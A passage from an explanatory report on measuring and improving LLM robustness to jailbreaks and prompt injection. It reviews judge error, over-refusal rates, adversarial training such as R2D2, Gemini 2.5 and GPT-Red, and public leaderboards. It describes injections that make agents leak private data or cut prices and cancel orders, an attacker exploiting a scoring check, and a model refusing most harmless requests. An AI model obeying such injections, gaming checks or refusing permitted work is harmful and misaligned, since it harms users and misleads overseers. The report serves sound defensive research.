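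The team labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged. This leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge recognises, so the result doesn't show how accurate judges are in general. The team chose this sample because most attempts fail, and labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. The *AI Security Leaderboard*'s judge, tested on 600 responses without this restriction, agreed with people 89% of the time. Still, the difficult responses decide the score of an attack with thousands of attempts, since a single wrong flag is enough to change it.

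In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. Someone who had relied on the reported rates and trained a model mainly to resist Best-of-N would have focused on the wrong attack.

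This correction is rough because it applies the error rate of a single response to a whole request, although a request with several flagged responses is more likely to contain a real jailbreak. If 22% of flagged responses are truly harmful and the errors are independent, a request with one flagged response has a 22% chance of containing a real jailbreak, and a request with ten has a 92% chance. The researchers therefore advise testers to collect several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

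The correction also ignores successes that the judge missed, which can be common. The *AI Security Leaderboard*'s judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology, where a miss could matter most. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that small changes that left a response just as harmful raised one judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. A defence that changes how a model writes could therefore lower the measured attack success rate without making the model safer.

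Using several judges does not solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. On some requests, the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The paper introduces two new test sets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which judges did best, which raises their average accuracy to 70% from 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). JudgeStressTest, intended for building better judges, contains 971 responses that at most one judge graded correctly.

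ReliableBench improves measurement by using a narrower set of requests. Harms that are hard to judge, such as subtle propaganda, may be left out even if attackers can cause them easily. Because the researchers chose the 41 requests partly based on the judges' results, the judges may also be somewhat less accurate on new responses.

Judging is much easier when an attack has a visible effect. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) compared two judges of attacks on agents with a human check. An attack counted only if the agent did what the attacker wanted, not if it merely read the malicious text. The judges agreed with the human check in 94% and 98% of cases, and every error found overstated the attacker's success. The doubts about judges therefore apply much more to jailbreak scores than to prompt-injection results for agents.

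### Counting refusals of harmless requests

Chao and colleagues also checked for over-refusal. Without any added defence, Llama 2 refused more than 60% of JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests, while Vicuna, another open model, refused 9%. Llama 2 also resisted most of their attacks better than Vicuna did, but at least some of this resistance may come from a tendency to refuse requests whether or not they are harmful.

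JailbreakBench marks any entry that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests. This catches only extreme cases, and Chao and colleagues call it a simple sanity check. They also admit that some of the harmless requests are borderline, so companies might disagree about whether a model should answer them.

*AdversariaLLM* compares its tools with four others, including those of HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and finds that none of the four measures over-refusal. Beyer and colleagues say that most papers on defences report general ability but not over-refusal. They consider this one of the easier problems to fix, since each harmless prompt needs only one response and no search for an attack.

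Testers also have to measure robustness and helpfulness under the same settings. A model trained with one system message may be robust and overcautious with that message, but less robust and less overcautious with another. A paper that reports robustness with the first message and helpfulness with the second combines scores that the model doesn't achieve together with either message.

### How little the tests have in common

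A common standard could draw on many existing datasets. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 public datasets on language model safety released between 2018 and the end of 2024. They cover bias and values as well as misuse, and only 13 of those released from August 2023 onwards are designed to elicit unsafe answers with techniques such as jailbreaks.

Developers used few of the public safety datasets. Of the 29 releases of leading models that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, as of July 2024, only 16 came with any safety figures, and 11 of those relied at least partly on undisclosed data. Across all 29, developers used only 14 of the public datasets, six of them just once. The nine popular benchmarks in the review drew on 26 datasets, 17 of which appeared in only one benchmark. A buyer in 2024 could rarely have compared two models on the same safety test. Röttger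 and colleagues argue that open, standard tests would also give developers a reason to make safer models, but they only counted datasets and did not test this claim.

*AdversariaLLM* aims to standardise the rest of the process. It contains twelve attacks, and a companion package contains thirteen judges and warns users when their settings differ from those of earlier work. It mainly covers models whose parameters are public, and does not yet directly support defences that wrap around a model, such as SmoothLLM. Its developers, Beyer and colleagues, acknowledge that earlier toolkits found few users, and attribute this to unreliable and inflexible software and a lack of academic credit for maintaining it.

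An error in a shared tool can spread to every paper that uses it, as the judges' shared mistakes show. But one correction then fixes the comparison for all of them, whereas somebody has to find each bug again when every paper uses its own version.

### The case for rough tests

Beyer and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposals. Strong attacks can take hundreds of thousands of queries for each request, so testing four times as many prompts costs four times as much. Small tests let university groups try more ideas, and choosing prompts carefully can make up for some of their smaller size. For MMLU, a general knowledge test, 100 well-chosen questions approximated the result on more than 15,000. But this finding concerns average ability and may not carry over to attacks.

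Another objection is that large effects show up even in small tests, and the retests of published defences support this. For example, nothing in Beyer's paper comes close to accounting for the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on MetaSecAlign. The strength of the attack therefore probably matters more than the number of prompts.

Beyer and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody may ever find an objective definition of a harmful answer. Researchers may have to keep improving their judges step by step, as they already do. As further evidence that a field can advance despite flawed tests, they note that improvements to image classifiers developed on one dataset have often carried over to others.

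These arguments are good reasons to accept a rough test of whether a defence works at all, but they are less persuasive when a developer has to choose between two defences with similar scores.

### What truer rankings are worth

Suppose attackers succeed on 50% of requests against one defence and 45% against another. A developer who tests each on 100 independent prompts will pick the worse one about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 prompts each, that happens about one time in 80. However, if the judge favours one defence, adding prompts does not reduce that bias.

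Choosing correctly also gains at most the five points between the two defences, and attackers would still succeed on 45% of requests. Better measurement helps more when one candidate is much stronger than the others but noise or a bad judge has hidden this.

Better evaluation can also reduce false claims. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published attack success rates often fail to support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger, because the rates measure different things or measure them badly. Correcting these errors can keep researchers from building on an attack that seems to work only because the judge misscores its outputs, or on a defence that seems to work only because of a bug.

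But a carefully run test can still give the wrong ranking if its attacks are weak, as the automated tests of CYGNET and RR did. More prompts, the right chat template and a perfect judge would have made the result more precise, but the ranking would still have been wrong.

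## Experiments that feed test results back into training and filters

A test ranks defences and also produces a collection of successful attacks. If developers train on these attacks, a stronger test could improve the model as well as measure it more accurately. Several companies and research groups have tried this, and the results depended heavily on how closely later attacks resembled the ones used in training.

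### From a successful attack to an updated system

The process is a loop with four steps:

1. Testers attack the system and keep the attacks that succeed.
2. The developer pairs each attack with the response the model should have given, or turns it into a rule or training example for a filter.
3. The developer retrains the model or updates the filter.
4. Testers attack the updated system with attacks that played no part in the update.

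Steps 1 and 4 are evaluation, step 2 produces a dataset, and defence begins at step 3, when the model or its filter changes. The loop therefore does not support the strong claim that tests protect an unchanged system. It could support a version of the middle claim if a developer used the same training method with better attacks and got a more robust model. Showing this requires an experiment that varies only the attacks, but developers usually change much else between models.

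Automation can make the boundary between evaluation and defence hard to see. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains an attacker, a defender and an evaluator together, and uses the evaluator's scores directly as the defender's reward. The evaluator's mistakes can therefore affect training as well as published results. If it marks a harmless answer as a failure, the defender learns to avoid harmless answers of that kind.

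### Fixed attacks and attacks that keep changing

The simplest approach is to train on a fixed set of attacks. *HarmBench* cites an early experiment of this kind by Jain and colleagues, which had negative results. The main weakness of this approach is that an attacker can run a new search against the retrained model.

*Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) examines an attack on models that find computer code to match a query. The attack inflates the model's similarity scores. Training only on attacked examples made the model more robust, but its score for finding the right code among the first five results fell from 88.0 to 42.6. Mixing in ordinary examples preserved search quality and made the model much more resistant to the old attacks, but it was still highly vulnerable to attacks generated on the retrained model.

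The alternative is to search for new attacks throughout training, as adversarial training for image classifiers does. This takes much more computation for language models than for image classifiers. The HarmBench team needed 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to produce one attack on a seven-billion-parameter model with GCG, the gradient attack. Ge and colleagues compromised by generating new attacks four times during training. The HarmBench team found a way to update the attacks continually.

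### R2D2 and the attacks it had not seen

The team's method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of 180 attacks. Before each update to the model, it takes eight attacks from the pool and improves them with five steps of GCG against the current model. It replaces a fifth of the pool every 50 updates to keep the attacks varied. For each attack x, training then reduces this quantity:

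−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x)

Here t is the agreeing phrase that GCG is designed to elicit, r is a fixed refusal, and p is the probability the model gives to each. The first term penalises a high probability of agreeing, and the second penalises a low probability of refusing. A third term, calculated on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

The run of 500 updates took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. Finding eight attacks from scratch for every update would have taken more than 1,300 processor-hours.

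The team applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B, an open model, and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base without R2D2. The table gives the share of test prompts that succeeded.

| Attack | Method | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradient search for a string of tokens | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoDAN | Evolutionary search for a readable prompt | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Human jailbreaks | Existing prompts written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
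| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | A language model tries many rewrites in a branching search | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 resisted GCG better than any other model in the study, but PAIR and TAP worked almost as well as before. HarmBench concluded that training may need to include several different attacks to produce robustness that generalises.

Even some of the large improvements may have little to do with the attacks used in training. Without any attack, Zephyr complied with about 65% of harmful requests, compared with 14.2% for R2D2. The difference between the two models under attack therefore reflects both learning to refuse plain requests and learning to resist attacks.

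R2D2 also seems to have learned to refuse prompts that look like GCG's. On requests with supporting context, such as a profile of a person to deceive, it complied 48% of the time without an attack and only 21% of the time when GCG added its string, so an attacker could do better by leaving the string out. Maple and colleagues later saw the same pattern in some of the models they tested.

R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation, compared with 6.5 for the standard chat version of Mistral 7B. This is a modest loss of general ability. MT-Bench doesn't measure over-refusal, which is the more likely side effect of training a model to give a fixed refusal.

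### Overlap between training and testing

Beyer and colleagues attribute this uneven result to how much each attack relies on a set opening phrase. GCG and AutoDAN both try to make the model begin with such a phrase, usually "Sure, here", followed by a description of the harmful content. R2D2 trained the model against these phrases, so the model also resisted AutoDAN but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which depends much less on them.

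Data leakage occurs when information about the test gets into training and makes the model look more robust than it is. The usual remedy is to keep training and test requests apart. HarmBench, for example, sets aside 100 of its 510 requests for development and asks researchers not to tune anything on the other 410. But even with separate requests, training and test still overlap if the test attacks aim for the same opening phrase as the attacks used in training.

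To look for signs of this leakage, Beyer and colleagues gave a range of models the same harmless prompt, which asked for a blog post about a software library. They measured the probability each model assigned to a reply beginning with the standard phrase. Several models trained for robustness, including Circuit Breakers, assigned it an extremely low probability. The prompt was harmless, so danger in the request can't explain this. Beyer and colleagues think the likely cause is similar phrases in the models' training data. If so, tests using attacks that aim for that phrase would overstate the models' robustness.

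This is weaker evidence that leakage inflates robustness than Beyer and colleagues suggest. They used a single prompt and did not train the same model with and without the overlap, so they did not measure how much robustness the overlap appears to add. Still, the explanation fits later results, since Nasr and colleagues broke Circuit Breakers completely with attacks that adapted to the model's replies. Beyer and colleagues want benchmarks to have separate training and test sets, with new test material released regularly, perhaps every quarter.

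### Google's training of Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind used this feedback loop on Gemini, a commercial model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of prompt injections that tell Gemini to send the attacker private information, such as the user's passport number. The attacker doesn't know the private information or the conversation in advance, so the same injection has to work on many users.

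The team first attacked an undefended version of Gemini 2.0. TAP succeeded in nearly 100% of test conversations in almost every setting, and creating a highly effective attack cost less than $10. The team then tested eight add-on defences. One of the most effective was a warning to the model, placed after the untrusted material, not to reveal private information.

To make the training data for Gemini 2.5, Google's researchers generated many conversations with different tools and types of private information, and inserted thousands of attacks that had worked. To get an example of good behaviour for each attack, they ran the model with the warning in place and kept the responses that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used reinforcement learning to teach it from attacks. The evaluation supplied the attacks and identified an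 existing defence, the warning, that could produce the correct responses.

The training data included attacks that misused the email tool but none that misused the calendar tool. The team then ran new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the share of test conversations in which each attack succeeded.

| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, used in training | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
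| Email, used in training | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, used in training | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, held out | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, held out | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, held out | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell by 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%, with similar falls for both tools. But an attacker can choose whichever attack works best, and TAP's success rate fell by 46 points on the email tool and by only about five on the calendar. The average fall on the calendar was large mainly because Beam Search, which produces strings of random-looking tokens, stopped working altogether.

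Shi and colleagues also tested 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were absent from training. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5, but nobody had adapted them to the newer model. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

The warning did far more than the training to stop the strongest attack. These are TAP's success rates on the calendar tool:

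| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 6.2% |

Choosing an existing defence after testing it lowered the measured success rate by almost 90 points in this experiment, which is good evidence for the middle claim. But the experiment covers only one scenario, and the warning could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to. Nasr and colleagues later defeated other defences made of protective text in nearly every scenario they tried, so a stronger search might defeat this one too.

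The effect of training is harder to estimate because Gemini 2.5 was also a new and more capable model. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and they think Gemini 2.5's greater ability reduced the improvement against TAP and Actor Critic. Comparing the two models could therefore understate the effect of training, but it could also overstate it if other changes to the model helped.

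They report no noticeable loss of general ability, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences. These results are reassuring about ordinary use, but they don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. Later in 2025, Nasr and colleagues used a search to hijack Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model in the same series, and succeeded in all 80 of their scenarios when the model had no added defence.

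### OpenAI's trained attacker

Google's attacks came from fixed search methods. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to attack other models, and used its attacks in training OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They argue that collections of human and automated attacks are too small, so models learn the particular patterns in them and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

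The attacker, GPT-Red, learned by playing against several defending models that trained at the same time. In each round, it could alter one thing the defender would read, such as a web page or an email, and could test attacks on the defender before submitting one. It earned a reward if its final attack worked and followed the rules. The defender's reward depended on both resisting the attack and completing the user's task, which discouraged it from refusing everything. OpenAI used about as much computing power for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and calls it the largest documented training run for safety.

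In early experiments, an attacker trained against a single defender settled on a narrow set of tricks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports a similar loss of variety when an attacker and a defender were trained together, and warns that this may leave the defender less robust to unfamiliar attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that using many defenders with different weaknesses kept the attacks more varied.

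An attacker that learns from a score also finds errors in the scoring. In one exercise, the defender was told never to output certain symbols. The attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploit ambiguous cases like this. For jailbreaks, the researchers reject attacks that supply the forbidden material and ask only for a translation or another superficial change. This addresses in practice, at least within their own tests, Rando and colleagues' complaint that researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

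The tests of GPT-5.6 held out more than Google's did:

- **Stronger attacks.** The model trained on the half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks that had succeeded least often, and the team tested it on the other half.
- **New tasks.** The team kept one dataset in each area, such as web search, out of training.
- **A new area.** They also kept out all tasks in which an agent writes and edits software.

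GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests, and did better than OpenAI's earlier models in all of them. Scoring errors prevent any model from reaching 100%, but a large share of the attacks in the hardest of the tests may have worked.

GPT-5.6 did better in other tests. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red generate new attacks on it in scenarios from a 2025 public contest, and on average fewer than 4% succeeded. After correcting one scoring error, they found that GPT-5.6 had also resisted every attack that human contestants wrote for those scenarios. It resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

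These figures come from the developer, and most measure resistance to the attacker that helped train the model. A different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red tends to miss. The human attacks provide some independent evidence, but they are a fixed set written for older models. The 4% is an average over attempts, so an attacker who can keep trying would probably do better. GPT-Red also had less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and attacks in images, so the results mainly cover prompt injection in text.

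GPT-Red also worked outside the training exercises. It practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

### Filters trained from written rules

A developer can also use test results to train a filter without changing the model. Anthropic's main example is *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which aims to stop universal jailbreaks. Its developers write a "constitution", a set of rules describing harmful and permissible kinds of content, and use it to generate artificial training examples. They add altered versions of these examples to make the filters more robust, and many harmless texts to reduce false alarms.

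The system has two filters. One checks the answer as the model produces it, and can stop many common jailbreaks whatever the prompt, because the answer reveals the harmful content. The other checks the user's input for attempts to get around the output filter, such as requests for a disguised answer. If testers find a kind of request that the rules do not cover, the developers can change the rules and generate new training data. This may generalise better than training on the testers' exact prompts, since the new rule covers a category of content.

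The later version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also changed the filters' design. Its output filter checks the answer together with the conversation, which helps it detect disguised content that might look harmless alone. To save computing, the system runs a more compute-intensive filter only on material that a lighter one has flagged, and it adds probes that monitor the model's internal activity. The paper concludes that the new system protects strongly against universal jailbreaks while keeping false alarms and computing requirements low enough for commercial use.

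These results only weakly support the idea that better tests can replace new defences. Tests may well have shown the developers which weaknesses to fix, but they needed new components to fix them in the second version, so testing alone cannot explain its improvements. The paper lists using automated attacks to improve the training data as future work.

### Whether better attacks produced the gains

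To measure the effect of better attacks, a researcher would train the same model several times with the same method, changing only the source of the attacks. No published study appears to do this with a full commercial model. In the closest experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5 model separately against three kinds of attacker. The first was an ordinary language model instructed to attack, the second could also test and refine its attacks on the defender, and the third learned during training. The model trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust in tests it had not trained on.

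This is the best direct evidence that feeding better attacks into an existing training method makes a language model more robust. However, the learning attacker also adapted to the defender and used more computing, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of attack quality. It measured only resistance to instructions typed into a chat. It may have used the same six tests that Wallace and colleagues later used for GPT-5.6. Five of those consisted of GPT-Red's own attacks, so using them would favour a model trained against a similar attacker.

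Training on stronger attacks may not protect a model against attacks of a different kind. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) varied the kind and strength of the attacks used to train models that rank or grade text. Training against small wording changes, including changes found with gradients, did not reliably protect the models when an attacker inserted new content. In some cases, stronger training was associated with lower robustness to inserted content. Training on inserted content protected best against that threat, but the protection usually carried over less well to other attacks.

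*Antares-Smaug* (2026) fine-tuned six versions of a model called Laya, each on 2,818 examples plus 761 extra ones. The extra examples were copies of existing ones in the control version and contained attacks in the other five, so any difference from the control came from the attacks rather than the amount of training. Training on noisy characters lowered the success rate of similar attacks by only 5.8 percentage points, and the success rate of a related kind not seen in training by 3.7 points. Training on any single kind of attack changed the success rate of a less similar kind, which worked through descriptions, by at most 0.6 points.

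Both experiments used models that score or choose among texts, so the effects may differ in size for a chatbot or an agent. But the results agree with those for R2D2 and with Freeman and colleagues' finding that 30,000 arguments of one type were only slightly more helpful than 500. A developer who wants to improve a model through testing would probably gain more from finding a different kind of attack than from finding many more of the same kind.

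## Public rankings and repeated tests of deployed models

In most of the experiments that fed attacks back into commercial models, the developer tested its own model. Comparing different companies' models requires a common test, which the companies' own safety documents rarely provide. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compares the documents of four companies. For example, Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 partly on a test from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, while OpenAI used an internal test for GPT-5.5. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* also notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. Several outside groups now attack many companies' models in the same way and publish the scores.

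### The same attacks on four companies' models

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, published its *AI Security Leaderboard* in July 2026. Its researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyber attacks.

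An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the 72 requests in any one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then on 24, and ran the full set only if the attack succeeded on at least half of the requests at both stages.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
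|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. Both kinds of attack worked best in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

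All four models faced the same attacks, requests and judge, so the gap most likely comes from the systems themselves. Differences in the companies' rules are unlikely to explain it. Experts had disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives requests, but even in those areas, every model refused almost every request as harmful when it was asked plainly. The developers of Grok and Gemini evidently wanted their models to refuse too, but their safeguards failed under attack.

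The zeros could also have come from a judge that missed successful jailbreaks. To check, FAR.AI's staff read 200 randomly chosen responses from two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks after a second review.

The comparison does not show which safeguard caused the difference in results. FAR.AI attacked each company's service from outside, so a refusal could come from the model's training, from a filter or from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. The test also used only harmful requests, so over-refusal could account for part of the good results.

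Newer models did not always resist attacks better. In FAR.AI's expert attacks, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology and Grok 4.5 had none. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

### Why FAR.AI calls its result a floor

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the ranking as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". FAR.AI left out attacks that repeatedly query the target and adapt to its replies, because running them on every request would have cost too much. Such attacks broke most published defences. A model that fails FAR.AI's test is certainly vulnerable, but one that passes has resisted only fixed combinations of mostly known techniques, in a chat without tools.

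Finding no universal jailbreaks is weak evidence even about those combinations. If 1,000 random attacks include no universal jailbreak, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks are universal jailbreaks. But FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, so about 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks.

The judge misses nearly a quarter of real successes, which also makes the counts conservative. If it misses them evenly, an attack has to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. In biology, where it missed a third, even an attack that worked on every request would score only about 67%. This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models. It can't be the whole explanation, because the ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 did reach the threshold. The judge's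 misses are therefore probably concentrated in particular kinds of response. FAR.AI argues that these errors don't affect the comparison between models, and the gap does seem too large for them to explain.

A ranking can also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June and the other three models two weeks later. It showed the companies its full results before publication so that they could improve their security. A company that acted promptly would already have changed its system by the time the public read its score.

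### Attack cost as a measure of robustness

An attack success rate does not show how much work an attacker had to do, so FAR.AI also reports a price per universal jailbreak. For Grok and Gemini, this is what it spent on queries in the random search, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found none on Claude or GPT, so it calculated a lower bound. If fewer than 0.3% of attacks work, an attacker would have to try more than 330 on average, which FAR.AI estimates would cost at least $14,200.

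That bound depends on the size of the search. The same figure of $14,200 appears for biology on Grok and Gemini, where the random search also found nothing. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 attacks without success, the bound would have been about ten times higher for the same models. FAR.AI's claim that the cost varied more than a hundredfold holds for Grok, where the ratio is at least 245, but the data for Gemini support a ratio of only about 51.

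The dollar amounts also depend on what the attacker is trying to do. For cyber attacks on Grok 4.5, the average cost per jailbreak was $24. A real attacker needs one jailbreak but has to confirm that it is reliable. FAR.AI estimated a cost of $206 for someone who tests attacks one at a time, drops weak ones early and stops at the first universal jailbreak. Without the early screening, the estimate is $954. The ranking of the models stayed the same when FAR.AI changed its assumptions, so the prices are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay.

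Even comparisons need some care because the calculation uses each company's prices. If xAI halved its charges, the measured cost of jailbreaking Grok would also halve, even if Grok's safeguards stayed the same. The calculation also assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. It doesn't include the attacker's time or the chance that the company notices hundreds of suspicious requests and closes the account.

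### Single messages and longer conversations

Cisco, which sells network and security products, attacked 15 models from five companies both with single messages and in conversations. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) reports gaps between the two attack success rates that range from −35 to +55 percentage points. These are some of the results, as given in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*:

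| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

In conversations, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded more than twice as often as attacks on Nova Micro, but a buyer who saw only the single-message results would have ranked Gemini far ahead. Like Li and colleagues in 2024, Cisco criticises widely used benchmarks such as HarmBench for relying on single messages.

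The results for Amazon's models show that the two tests differed in more than length. An attacker who can send several messages can always start with the single message that works best, so the worst case for a conversation can't be better than the worst case for one message. Nova Micro's lower rate in conversations must therefore come from different or weaker attacks, not from the model becoming safer the longer an attacker talks to it.

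Some positions in the ranking are also uncertain. Cisco sent 30,090 single messages but held only 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model if it divided them evenly. With samples that small, chance could easily explain the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in conversations, but not the difference between either of them and Gemini.

Cisco also counted much milder harms than FAR.AI. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, hate speech, profanity and specialised advice were the most common kinds of content in the single-message failures. Companies disagree about whether a model may swear or give medical advice, so a high score may partly reflect a deliberate choice by the developer.

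Switching on reasoning cut the success rate of adversarial conversations against Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%, a larger effect than most differences between companies. Neither figure alone describes the model, and a customer who changes the setting to save money may not realise that it also affects security. A good test can help here without a new defence, since a customer who learned of the result could halve the measured risk by switching reasoning on.

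Cisco recommends that companies publish separate rates for each attack strategy and review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models would have needed that review. Cisco also concludes that customers need guardrails and monitoring outside the model. This advice is reasonable and other researchers give it too, but Cisco has a commercial interest in it. Its tests covered the models without the extra protection that many products add, so the need for that protection may look greater than it is in practice.

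### Gray Swan's tracker and prompt injection

Gray Swan opened its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. The attacks come from the company's public contests, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. For prompt injection, the main score is the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. iAfrica, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Like Nemotron, Moonshot's models have public parameters, and iAfrica reports that such models were generally easier to manipulate.

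The score of 2.3% also understates Argon's worst case, since the strongest attacker in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* succeeded against it in about a third of cases. The two tests used different tasks, but the comparison suggests that a model at the top of a public ranking can still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts and has more attempts.

Gray Swan's contests also produce scores for jailbreaks and other failures. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron. Gray Swan tests chemical and biological safeguards separately. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance of failing within one attempt for chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance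 for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

The company has mixed interests. Gray Swan (2026) says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, but it also carries out private evaluations for AI laboratories. It developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, though Nvidia's model came last for prompt injection. The tracker's list of changes for 2 December includes new prompt-injection results for an entry labelled "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)". Cygnet is Gray Swan's line of protected models, so the company appears to be ranking one of its own products.

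Laboratories also help design the contests. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK and US government institutes co-wrote the paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) on an earlier prompt-injection contest. Their involvement gives developers early access to useful attacks, but it also means that outsiders can't treat the results as wholly independent. The results were still unfavourable to the companies, as none of the 13 models in that contest resisted every attack (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

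### Whether prompt injection is getting harder

In an earlier Gray Swan comparison, in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was the model most resistant to prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of 100 would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The actual rate was lower probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts on those achieved little.

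The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that by August 2026, in another Gray Swan test, attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The tests differed, and The Decoder describes the earlier attacks as "very strong", so the two single-attempt figures do not show that robustness improved more than twentyfold.

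Results within the August test are more useful because every model faced the same 1,130 attacks. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.5% within 15 attempts, 3.5 points worse than the newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 had given an average below 4%, but that figure was per attempt. The outside test, which allowed repeated attempts, gave customers a higher figure.

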